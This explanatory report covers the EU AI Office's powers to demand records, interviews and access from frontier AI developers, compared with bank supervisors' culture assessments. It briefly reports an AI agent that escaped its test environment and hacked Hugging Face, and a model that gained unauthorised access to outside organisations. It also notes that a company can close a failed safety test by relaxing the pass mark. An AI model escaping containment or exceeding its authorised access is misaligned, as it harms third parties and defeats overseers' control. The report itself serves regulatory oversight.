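# Legal powers to obtain information, documents and interviews from frontier AI developers

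## How supervisors and AI regulators obtain information by law

An information power is a legal power to obtain records, answers, interviews or access from a company. Legislatures grant such powers where a company's failure can hurt people who had no say in its decisions. Some of the oldest are in banking, where US federal examiners have inspected the records of national banks since the 1860s. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), came under comparable powers much later. In the European Union, these powers date from the summer of 2026 and belong to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act for general-purpose AI models and some AI systems.

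Bank supervisors use the information they obtain partly to judge a bank's risk culture, the shared habits and assumptions that determine how its people treat risk. For AI companies, the usual term is safety culture. Most of the evidence about it is held inside the company, so whether an outsider can judge it at all depends largely on legal powers to obtain information.

### Supervision and investigation

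Supervision is continuing oversight of a company, and it needs no suspicion of a breach. A bank examiner visits because the supervisor's annual plan calls for an examination. The examiner can ask for the minutes of the credit committee, read a sample of loan files and question the head of risk. The bank cannot refuse on the ground that it has done nothing wrong. An investigation, by contrast, is an inquiry into a possible breach of a particular rule. A prosecutor who wants to search the same bank must first give a judge some reason to believe that someone committed an offence, and the search must relate closely to that offence.

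Suppose a bank's loan committee approved a very large loan in ten minutes, over the objection of its own risk analyst, and the borrower repaid in full. A prosecutor would have no case, but a bank examiner would learn something about how the bank makes decisions and could raise it years before a similar loan went bad. Weak safety culture usually breaks no rule at the time either, and it may do no visible damage for a long time, so a regulator with only investigative powers will tend to discover it after an accident.

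The AI Office's powers fall between those of a bank examiner and those of a prosecutor. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows the AI Office to open a formal investigation of an AI system only on "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance", but the Office may use its other powers over that system earlier, on its own initiative. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may request whatever it needs to assess a model developer's compliance, also without alleging a breach. In both cases the inquiry must concern compliance with the Act, whereas a bank examiner can ask whether managers run the bank prudently. The best basis for asking about safety culture is probably the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code that developers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories commit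 to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Commission has announced that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

### Seven questions about any information power

Two regulators can both have "the power to request information" and be in quite different positions. Seven questions bring out the differences.

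1. Whom can the regulator ask? Some powers reach only the company. Others extend to individual managers and employees, or to contractors and parent companies.
2. What can it ask for? A statute may list particular documents or cover anything relevant. It may also oblige the company to write new explanations, which matters when nobody recorded the reasons for a decision.
3. What is the trigger? An examiner needs none. Other powers depend on a suspicion, an incident or the failure of an earlier request.
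4. What form does the demand take? It can be a letter, a binding decision, an interview, a visit or access to software.
5. Where does the power apply? Officials can rarely enter premises in another country, and many frontier AI developers have their headquarters outside the EU.
6. What protections apply? Typical ones are a right to be heard, legal privilege (the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers), protection of business secrets and limits on later use of the material.
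7. What is the penalty for refusal? Without one, the power amounts to an invitation.

The form of a demand affects the company's protections and the penalty it faces, even when the document requested is the same. For example, when the AI Office wants a document about an AI system, it can send a "simple request", which the company may ignore, although a misleading reply can bring a fine. It can also adopt a decision, which the company must obey but can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

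### Why a regulator of safety culture needs unpublished information

Frontier AI developers publish policies for handling dangerous capabilities and reports on new models, but they choose what to include. A published report describes which dangers the company tested for and its final decision to release the model. It rarely shows that an engineer asked for two more weeks, who overruled the request, or how an earlier draft described the results. Companies have good reasons to keep such records private, including security, trade secrets and staff privacy, and employees might write less candidly if they expected publication. But these records show how people at the company handle inconvenient safety concerns.

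Within weeks of gaining its powers, the AI Office found voluntary disclosure inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by the broadcaster Euronews, describes two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that Commission officials were still questioning the two companies in late November. The requests concern technical and organisational controls, which are a narrower subject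 than a culture assessment would cover, but the AI Office found voluntary disclosure insufficient even for that purpose.

### Two sets of powers: models and systems

EU law distinguishes AI models from AI systems, and the AI Office has one set of powers over models and another over certain systems. General-purpose AI models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and developers can build them into many products. An AI system is the working product. The legal definition, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. ChatGPT is an AI system made up of a model and the parts OpenAI has added, such as the chat window, standing instructions, filters and web search.

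Articles 88 to 94 cover the models. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, the Commission alone supervises and enforces the duties of model providers, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. National authorities may ask the Commission to act but cannot act themselves. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must generally keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to belong to this group, which includes frontier models, if its training used more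 than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on AI model providers took effect a year after the duties did. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission, acting through the AI Office, could demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies that build on a model may complain to the AI Office about its provider. A panel of independent scientists may also send a formal alert about a risky model, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

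The European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss risk practices with a provider. It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. But it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, had found the earlier approach "very cooperative".

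It is less clear how far these powers reach into a company's internal testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Two limits in the Act leave room for argument. The Act applies to model providers when they place a model on the EU market, and an agent that escapes during a test may never have reached any market. Article 2(6), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts models and systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. This uncertainty matters because many of the decisions that reveal a company's safety culture come before release.

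### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

Articles 75 to 75d cover the systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added Articles 75a to 75d and rewrote Article 75(1), which sets their scope. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the AI Act's general date of application.

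Article 75(1) makes the AI Office the only supervisor for two groups of systems. One consists of systems that use a general-purpose AI model from the same provider, or from another provider in the same undertaking (EU law's term for a business as an economic whole, which can include several companies in a group). The other consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Those are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU which the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The same-developer rule has four exceptions, which the European Commission's *Article 75* sets out with the amended text:

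- systems related to products under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices and toys;
- systems in point 2 of Annex III, which concerns critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, so far as they fall under Article 74(6);
- systems for the administration of justice, in point 8 of Annex III.

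These systems remain under national authorities, often a specialist regulator for the sector. For instance, a bank's financial supervisor generally also oversees the bank's high-risk AI systems. The exceptions do not apply to the large-platform group. Article 75(1) covers deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, only when they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. A hospital that uses ChatGPT therefore answers to a national authority for its own conduct, as does a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model. The Council of the EU stressed in a working paper on the proposal that national authorities would continue to supervise such start-ups.

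Within this scope, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products on sale comply with EU law. The new articles add to those powers and also limit them. The resulting powers include inspections of company premises, which the articles on models do not provide for.

| Question | Models (Articles 88–94) | Systems (Articles 75–75d) |
|---|---|---|
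| Whom? | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Providers of the systems in Article 75(1), and deployers in the same undertaking |
| For what? | Documents, information, access to the model | Documents, data, explanations, access to the system |
| Trigger? | No suspicion for an information request | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach for a formal investigation; other powers available earlier |
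| Form? | Requests and model evaluations | Simple requests, binding decisions, remote and on-site inspections |
| Where? | No power to enter premises | Business premises in the EU |
| Protections? | Procedural rights under Article 94 | Rights of defence, access to the file, protection of business secrets, court review |
| Penalty? | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines, plus daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

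How much the AI Office uses either set of powers will depend partly on staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. The amended Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

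### One company under both sets

OpenAI trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, so it falls under the rules for both models and systems. If the AI Office wants to know whether OpenAI cut short its safety tests before releasing a model, it can demand the test records and evaluate the model itself, because the duty to assess systemic risk applies to the model. But Articles 88 to 94 do not let its officials enter an office and question the testers. If it wants to know whether ChatGPT makes clear to users that they are talking to a machine, it can inspect premises in the EU, because that duty applies to the system. The AI Office therefore has the more intrusive power for the less dangerous problem. This mismatch will last for some time, because the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the AI Office can check a chatbot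 mainly against the rules on transparency and prohibited practices.

Anthropic is in the same position with its Claude models and the Claude chatbot. If another company builds a recruitment tool on a Claude model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If the national authority cannot proceed because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then pass on the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

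ChatGPT also falls under Article 75(1) of the AI Act by a second route. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, with the additional duties due by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that it remains unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT either way, since OpenAI builds both the model and the product. But for a designated service, the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act become the starting point for assessing the AI system. Under the regulation's recitals (its explanatory part), officials may use information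 obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

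## The evidence a culture assessment uses

Whether an AI regulator has enough legal power depends on what it wants to find out. A culture assessment is a structured judgement of a company's safety or risk culture, based on documents, surveys, interviews and observation. Bank supervisors have published detailed accounts of how they assess culture, which give a fair idea of what a similar assessment of a frontier AI developer would require.

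The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), began assessing behaviour and culture in 2010, after the financial crisis convinced it that boards with adequate formal structures could still behave badly. Its 2015 book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, explains the method to other supervisors. By then DNB had carried out more than 50 assessments at banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices, mostly of senior management. More than half of the boards had serious cultural problems, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody contradicted. That share probably overstates how common such problems are in the sector, because DNB selects firms by risk and often acts on earlier concerns.

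### How DNB assesses a board

DNB compares culture to an iceberg. The visible part is how people behave when they make decisions, lead and communicate. The group's dynamics and its members' shared beliefs lie underneath. Each step of an assessment gives the examiners a different view of these layers.

An assessment starts with a desk study, in which examiners review the firm's business model, governance, incentives and staff surveys. They then choose one strategic decision to follow in detail, such as an acquisition or a product launch, and collect the board minutes, scenario plans and other papers behind it. This focus makes the later questions harder to evade. A director asked whether the board welcomes dissent will probably say yes, but a director asked who objected to last year's acquisition, and what happened next, has to describe an event that the examiners can check against the papers.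 Documents are also the only evidence that people produced before the assessment began, although minutes usually record the decision more fully than the argument about it.

A staff survey shows how common a view is and whether views differ between levels of the firm, which a few dozen interviews cannot establish. For example, DNB asks employees whether their managers live up to the firm's core values, and adds some open questions. The answers rarely explain why people hold a view.

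Board members also fill in a self-assessment of their conduct and the board's dynamics. Some have sent in a CV instead, or a letter saying they did not understand the questions. DNB generally insists on an answer. It attributes the difficulty to the sector, which promotes people for technical ability and seldom asks them to reflect on how they work together.

Interviews are the core of the method. At banks and insurers, DNB interviews members of the management board and the supervisory board (roughly, the non-executive directors), other staff, and sometimes people in risk, compliance and audit. The examiners compare each person's formal role in the chosen decision with what that person did. They ask for specific incidents and listen for repeated words. On one board, members kept mentioning "respect", so the examiners asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the members were still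 getting to know one another and were too polite to criticise plainly, which DNB treated as a risk. No survey designed in advance would have included a question about that word. Interviews also prevent colleagues from helping to compose the answers, as they could with written replies.

Board observation is the only step that does not depend on someone's account of what happened. Two examiners attend a meeting and focus more on the process than the subject. They note who speaks and for how long, whom the chair calls on, and how much room there is for dissent. Examiners have seen meetings in which one or two people did nearly all the talking, and others in which the board approved decisions with hardly any discussion.

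One objection to observing meetings is that people behave differently when a supervisor is watching. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, had the same doubt but told a Dutch magazine that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". A chief executive may not be well placed to judge whether colleagues were behaving as usual, however. DNB accepts that one meeting cannot support major conclusions, and it usually observes late in the assessment to test the view it has already formed.

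The examiners then look for patterns. Each interviewer sorts the findings alone before the team compares them, and the team accepts a conclusion only if findings from several tools support it. Supervisors from outside the team, including some from the AFM, the Dutch regulator of financial markets, challenge the findings and later the final judgement. The team's rating of red, orange or green determines how forcefully DNB intervenes.

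Critics call this kind of evidence subjective because much of it consists of perceptions. DNB answers that perceptions cause behaviour. If engineers believe that raising an objection will harm their careers, they will keep quiet whether or not the belief is true. This is a good reason to collect perceptions, but it does not show that examiners interpret them correctly. DNB relies on the comparison between tools and the outside challenge to check those interpretations.

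The last step is feedback to the board, which DNB prefers to give in conversation. A later column on VoxEU, a policy website for economists, drew on DNB's experience to argue that supervisors cannot simply enforce responsible behaviour. The conversation also gives the examiners evidence of whether directors recognise the pattern and are willing to question it. If a board cannot do so, it belongs in the red category, and DNB moves from persuasion to formal pressure.

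This evidence depends on candour, which the law can only partly secure. Firms must submit to the assessment, and some assessments have led to the dismissal of board members, so interviewees have reason to be careful. DNB acknowledges that insiders usually need to trust examiners before telling them what is really going on. It therefore begins with a face-to-face meeting at which it admits the tension between compulsion and openness. It reports that people often end up sharing more than they intended.

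The method's effectiveness is harder to establish. An independent consultancy asked board members at nine institutions, outside experts and the finance ministry about the method, and their reactions were mostly positive. But their approval is weak evidence that the method prevents failures. DNB also anonymises its cases, so outsiders cannot compare its judgements with what later happened at the firms.

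### From Dutch practice to European guidance

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, set out its expectations in its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024). In it, the ECB notes that internal governance and risk management are already part of its yearly review of each bank. The consultancy Deloitte lists the draft's four components of a sound risk culture: leadership and tone from the top, open communication and challenge, accountability for risks, and incentives.

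The ECB has since reconsidered the guide as part of an effort to simplify its rulebook. In an October 2025 speech, the ECB said it expected to publish the final version "well into 2026". In June 2026 Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, announced in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (2026) that the guide was under in-depth review. According to PwC Legal, a report on observed good practices will replace it. The ECB has confirmed that its publications create no obligations beyond the law. Its examiners can still gather evidence about culture because their powers come from legislation, but they will have less of a written standard to hold a bank to.

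### The Irish review of five banks

The Central Bank of Ireland borrowed DNB's method and some of its staff after a scandal over tracker mortgages. The interest rates on these mortgages should have followed the ECB's, but banks overcharged thousands of customers and by mid-June 2018 had paid them more than €557 million in redress and compensation. In October 2017 the finance minister asked the central bank to report on the culture of the retail banks. Its report, *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks* (2018), covers AIB, Bank of Ireland, permanent tsb, Ulster Bank and KBC Bank Ireland, and concentrates on their executive committees, the senior managers who run each bank day to day.

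| Tool | Amount across the five banks |
|---|---|
| Desk study | About 1,400 hours over two months |
| Survey | More than 500 respondents, 6,500 answers |
| Self-assessment | 75 questionnaires, 1,575 answers |
| Interviews | 75 interviews, 112 hours in total |
| Observation | 10 executive meetings, more than 30 hours |

In the desk study, the reviewers tracked about two decisions at each bank. They chose recent, complex ones that required the bank to weigh customers' interests against profit. They judged how the bank had reached each decision, not whether it was right. The survey went mainly to managers one level below the executive committee, who deal with its members regularly. At least two examiners attended every interview and observation.

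All five banks had begun to give customers' interests more weight, but all still had more to do. One interviewee complained that banks carry on as before and then "do a customer impact assessment at the end". Several executive committees were still busy with urgent problems, as they had been during the financial crisis, and had little time for longer-term change. Some returned to a command-and-control style of leadership under pressure. Many banks also measured their progress against the crisis, which made almost any improvement look large. Senior managers kept referring operational decisions upwards, and executives found it hard to delegate them, so the committees' agendas filled up. Someone reading the agendas could have seen that they were too full, but would have needed to talk to both groups to understand why they stayed that way.

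The Central Bank of Ireland describes its review as a snapshot of one layer of each organisation. The Financial Services Union (2018), which represents bank staff, objected that frontline employees had too little voice in it. The objection is fair, because a branch employee who sells mortgages may know things about how customers are treated that never reach an executive. Irish law limits what the central bank can disclose about a single firm, so the public findings are anonymous and combine results from the five banks. Each bank received its own results in private and had to submit a plan to address them.

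### The Commonwealth Bank inquiry

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, published far more about a single bank, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest financial institution. In 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, sued the bank over repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering law. Earlier scandals had involved financial advice and insurance. APRA appointed a panel of three to find out what in the bank's governance, accountability and culture had contributed to these problems. The panel reported after a little over six months, in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018). APRA staff and the consultancy Oliver Wyman did much of the fieldwork.

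The inquiry reviewed more than 10,000 documents, including board papers, audit reports, personnel data and emails. The panel and its team conducted over 90 interviews with current and former directors and staff. They sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 employees and received around 6,000 responses. They held 11 confidential focus groups with about 110 managers chosen at random from several parts of the bank.

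The panel used the documents to trace a warning through the organisation. Internal auditors gave the bank's anti-money-laundering controls their most serious rating, red, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the second report, they noted that an issue from the first had not progressed "due to a lack of ownership". The board's audit committee discussed that report in August 2015 but made no formal referral to the risk committee, whose papers did not reflect the seriousness of the problem until November 2016. The audit committee's members did not routinely receive the full red reports, and members other than the chair seldom asked for them. The panel also compared original reports with the summaries that reached directors. In one case, the summary of an external review contained essentially only the good news. The panel found several such cases but no systematic practice.

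The panel learned things from interviews that the papers left out. Risk committee members who did not also sit on the audit committee could not recall receiving the red reports. Others said the risk committee's chair worked so closely with the chief risk officer that they had the impression the real meeting had taken place beforehand, which minutes could hardly have recorded. Senior executives called their own executive committee an "advisory panel" to the chief executive and tended not to raise concerns about one another's divisions. The executive committee's agendas and papers for 2017 supported this account, as the panel found little sign in them of open challenge or shared attention to emerging risks.

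In the survey, 95% of executive general managers were confident that they would be protected if they reported misconduct through a confidential channel, compared with 68% of middle managers. The panel also examined some individual whistleblower cases and found that the bank had followed its policy in every one. An assessor with only the case files would have concluded that the system worked, and would have missed the people who did not trust it enough to use it.

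The most useful evidence may have come from combining the focus groups with the bank's records of known problems. The bank had run a campaign since 2014 to encourage staff to speak up, and it had succeeded. Managers said they felt safe raising issues, and the number of recorded issues rose. But managers also said that action could take a long time, and an internal audit report from June 2017 confirmed this. Over three years, the average time to resolve the most serious issues had grown from 200 to 275 days. A survey about speaking up would have given the bank a good mark, even though employees were learning from the growing backlog not to expect much when they raised a problem.

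Laker and colleagues concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the Commonwealth Bank. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a good safety culture includes "chronic unease", a constant alertness to what might go wrong, but the panel found "chronic ease" at the bank. The evidence for this is detailed and comes from several independent sources. However, the panel already knew about the scandals, so it could look for the habits that had led to them. A supervisor examining the same bank in 2012 would have had to pick out those habits without knowing which ones would matter, and the inquiry cannot show how often that would succeed.

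APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia Progress Report* (January 2018) describes the documents, which included emails and internal staff communications, as "requested of and voluntarily produced by" the bank. The bank also arranged the interviews and enabled the survey and focus groups. But APRA had legal powers it could use if needed, and it set the bank's capital requirements. After the final report, it made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). A company facing such a supervisor has strong reasons to cooperate, so the case is poor evidence that an AI developer would open its files to a regulator with less leverage.

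When the report was published, APRA (2018) announced that it had accepted an enforceable undertaking (a legally binding promise) from the bank. The consultancy Promontory then monitored the bank's reform plan and had written thirteen progress reports by the time Commonwealth Bank (2021) declared the plan complete. But the chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank still had to demonstrate that the changes would last.

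### The evidence an AI developer would need to provide

Between them, the Dutch, Irish and Australian assessments used six kinds of evidence. Each has an equivalent at a frontier AI developer.

1. Internal records of decisions. These would include the minutes of the meeting that approved a model's launch, the test results its members had in front of them, and internal messages about a failed safety test. Drafts of the published safety report are valuable too, because an assessor can see whether someone softened a finding on its way to senior management or the public.
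2. Candid accounts from staff. An assessor would interview the researchers who tested the model, the managers who set the launch date, the executives who approved it and people who have since left the company. Good questions concern a particular launch: who could have delayed it, who wanted to, and what happened when they said so. Staff would need to be able to answer without their manager in the room.
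3. Survey data. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they agree that they could delay a launch over a safety concern without harming their careers. The assessor would need the results by team and seniority, since a company-wide average could hide a safety team that has lost confidence in its leaders.
4. Sight of live decisions. The closest equivalent to a bank's board meeting is a launch review or a meeting of the company's safety committee. The assessor would watch whether an objection from the head of safety leads to a real discussion. If staff settle such matters in a chat channel, the assessor would need to read the channel while the discussion is going on.
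5. Records of raised concerns and their outcome. A developer's log might cover failed evaluations, security incidents, unexpected behaviour by models and reports from whistleblowers. For each entry, the assessor would want to know who was responsible, how often the deadline moved and how the matter ended. A failed test can lead to a safer model, but a company can also close the entry by relaxing the pass mark or granting an exception.
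6. Repeat access over time. An assessor would return after major launches with the same questions and ask for the same data. Leaders, teams and models can all change within a year, so a single assessment soon goes out of date. Repeat visits would also allow a comparison between a launch with no particular deadline and one that the company hurried because a competitor had just released a better model.

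## Demands for records and written answers

A regulator that wants a company's internal records usually starts by asking for them in writing. Letters from a bank supervisor and the AI Office can look similar, with a list of documents, some questions and a deadline, but the AI Office must be able to give a much stronger reason for wanting each document.

### What bank supervisors can ask for

US bank examiners need almost no reason to demand records. Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code, which descends from the National Bank Act of 1864, covers national banks. It gives examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury bureau, power to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". Section 1820 gives examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation the same power in almost the same words. Neither section lists the documents examiners can request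 or requires a request to relate to a particular rule. An examiner can ask for a loan file, the minutes of the pay committee or the results of a staff survey, because all are part of the bank's affairs. The nearest thing to a relevance test in section 481 concerns affiliates, meaning other companies in the bank's group. An examination of the bank covers their affairs as far as necessary to show how they are connected with the bank and how those connections affect it.

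In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court explained how unusual a supervisor's power to inspect records is. The case concerned whether New York's attorney general could demand lending records from national banks. A "visitor", the old legal term for an official who oversees a corporation on the state's behalf, may inspect its books "at any time for any or no reason". An attorney general who sues a bank, by contrast, must follow the rules of litigation, and judges will stop an undirected search through the bank's files.

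British law sets a mild test for demanding information from financial firms. Under section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, two regulators can require a firm, by written notice, to provide information or documents within a reasonable period. They are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how firms treat customers and markets. The material must be "reasonably required in connection with" the regulator's functions under the Act. The PRA's general objective is to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises, so it can easily justify asking how a board deals with bad news. Section 165 also covers people connected with the firm, including current and former employees, so the PRA could write to a risk manager who left last year and ask for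 any notes they still have of a meeting.

In the euro area, Article 10 of the Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation (Regulation 1024/2013) lets the ECB require "all information that is necessary" to carry out its tasks. It can demand this from banks, their holding companies, people who belong to either, and contractors that perform outsourced work. It can also require the same information at regular intervals, so it can follow a bank over several years without justifying each request anew. The ECB's tasks are broad, which gives the power a wide reach even though "necessary" sounds stricter than the British "reasonably required". Under Article 4, these tasks include checking that a bank has robust governance, risk management, internal controls and pay policies. A bank that wanted to withhold its bonus rules would have to argue that they are unrelated to any of these.

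### Article 91 of the AI Act

The AI Office's main power to obtain model developers' records comes from Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 91(1) lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation it must already draw up under Articles 53 and 55, such as its account of how it trained and tested the model. The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. Minutes, emails, drafts and staff surveys will mostly count as additional information, so a culture assessment would depend heavily on how "necessary" is interpreted.

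The ECB can ask for any information it needs to supervise a bank, while the AI Office can ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. Under Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), this compliance work includes routine monitoring as well as investigating possible infringements.

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted "necessary" in the AI Act, but it has in competition law, where the Commission's requests must meet a similar test. There, the Court asks whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that a document would help it decide whether the suspected breach took place. If the Court takes the same approach to the AI Act, the test will be fairly easy to meet. An email in which a tester asks for two more weeks before a launch would easily qualify, because it bears on whether the developer assessed the model's risks properly. The bonus plan of the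 executive who refused the request would be harder to obtain, because the AI Office would need to name a duty in the Act that the plan helps it check.

Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The stated purpose lets the company check whether each question is necessary. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for the company to make that check. An AI Office letter that gave its purpose only as "understanding your safety culture" would be open to the same challenge.

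The duty to specify also makes it hard to request records that officials don't know exist. The AI Office can ask for every draft of a safety report, but it will probably not ask for the chat channel where testers argued about the report unless someone has mentioned it. The Australian panel that examined the Commonwealth Bank could use a surprising document to find the next one. The AI Office can do the same by letter, but more slowly, because each step has a new deadline.

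Article 91 requires the provider or its representative to supply the information, through people with authority to speak for the provider. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete. The article does not let the AI Office address a demand to an individual engineer or a former employee, whereas section 165 lets the PRA do so in Britain.

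Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission had in effect begun this dialogue before it had any enforcement powers. On 31 July 2026, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's hacking incidents, according to Reuters's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Dialogue seems to affect who receives a formal demand. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Dialogue saves everyone work, but a company has no duty under Article 91 to answer questions the AI Office raises only in conversation.

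The Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf. Under the implementing rules in SpringLex (2025), one member must make the request as rapporteur, with the support of at least a third of the panel (20 experts). The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, so the panel does not have to connect it to a provider's compliance. The European Commission describes those tasks mainly in terms of models: warning of systemic risks, and advising on how to classify and evaluate models. The panel could therefore make a good case for seeing the records of a failed containment test, but it would struggle to justify requesting a staff survey about culture.

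### Demands about AI systems

Under Article 75a(3), the AI Office can seek information about AI systems such as ChatGPT through either a simple request or a binding decision. Both must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information sought and the deadline. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a simple request must also state that the company does not have to answer. The AI Office sends a copy of either to the market surveillance authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

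The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, designed with physical products in mind, largely determines which records and written answers the AI Office can demand. They include technical specifications, data and other information on whether a product complies, details of the supply chain, and who owns a website. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act adds training and testing data and, under strict conditions, source code. These records can show that a chatbot fails to tell users they are talking to a machine, but they are less likely to show that an employee noticed the failure months earlier and could not get anyone to fix it, unless the AI Office asks for that history as information on compliance.

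Article 75a(6)(b) allows the AI Office to order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order keeps evidence from being deleted, though it does not give the Office access to it. Many companies set chat messages to delete automatically after a few weeks or months. If staff argued in chat about a product's launch, a request made the following year would produce only the approved minutes. An early retention order could preserve the messages, along with abandoned drafts and test results left out of the final report.

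Articles 88 to 94, which cover models, do not empower the AI Office to order a developer to retain records. The AI Office might instead issue a retention order about a product. Article 75a(6)(b) refers to obligations "under this Regulation", which taken literally would include a model developer's duties, but the AI Office may use it only when supervising AI systems. An order about ChatGPT could probably protect records of how a GPT model behaves inside ChatGPT, but probably not the records of a model that OpenAI tested and never put into a product, which may contain some of the most revealing arguments about safety. The Code of Practice is a partial substitute. Its signatories agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to show them to the AI Office on request, though each company decides which decisions were key.

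### Whether a company must answer a "simple request" about a model

According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first Article 91 letters "Simple request for information", though they were not as simple as that may suggest. The title is also confusing because answering a simple request is optional under Article 75a and under the Digital Services Act, where the Commission often sends one before a binding request. For example, it wrote to Microsoft on 14 March 2024 about the risks of generative AI in its search engine Bing, then on 17 May sent a legally binding request for internal documents and data, due ten days later (European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024)).

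Article 91 makes no such distinction and says that the company "shall supply the information requested". The warning about fines that each request must contain also suggests that companies have to answer. Under Article 75a, a binding decision warns the company about "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, but a simple request leaves out "incomplete", since a company that need not answer at all can hardly be faulted for a partial answer. Under Article 91, the warning must include "incomplete" in every request. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen also told the European Parliament that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August 2026, as Agence Europe reported.

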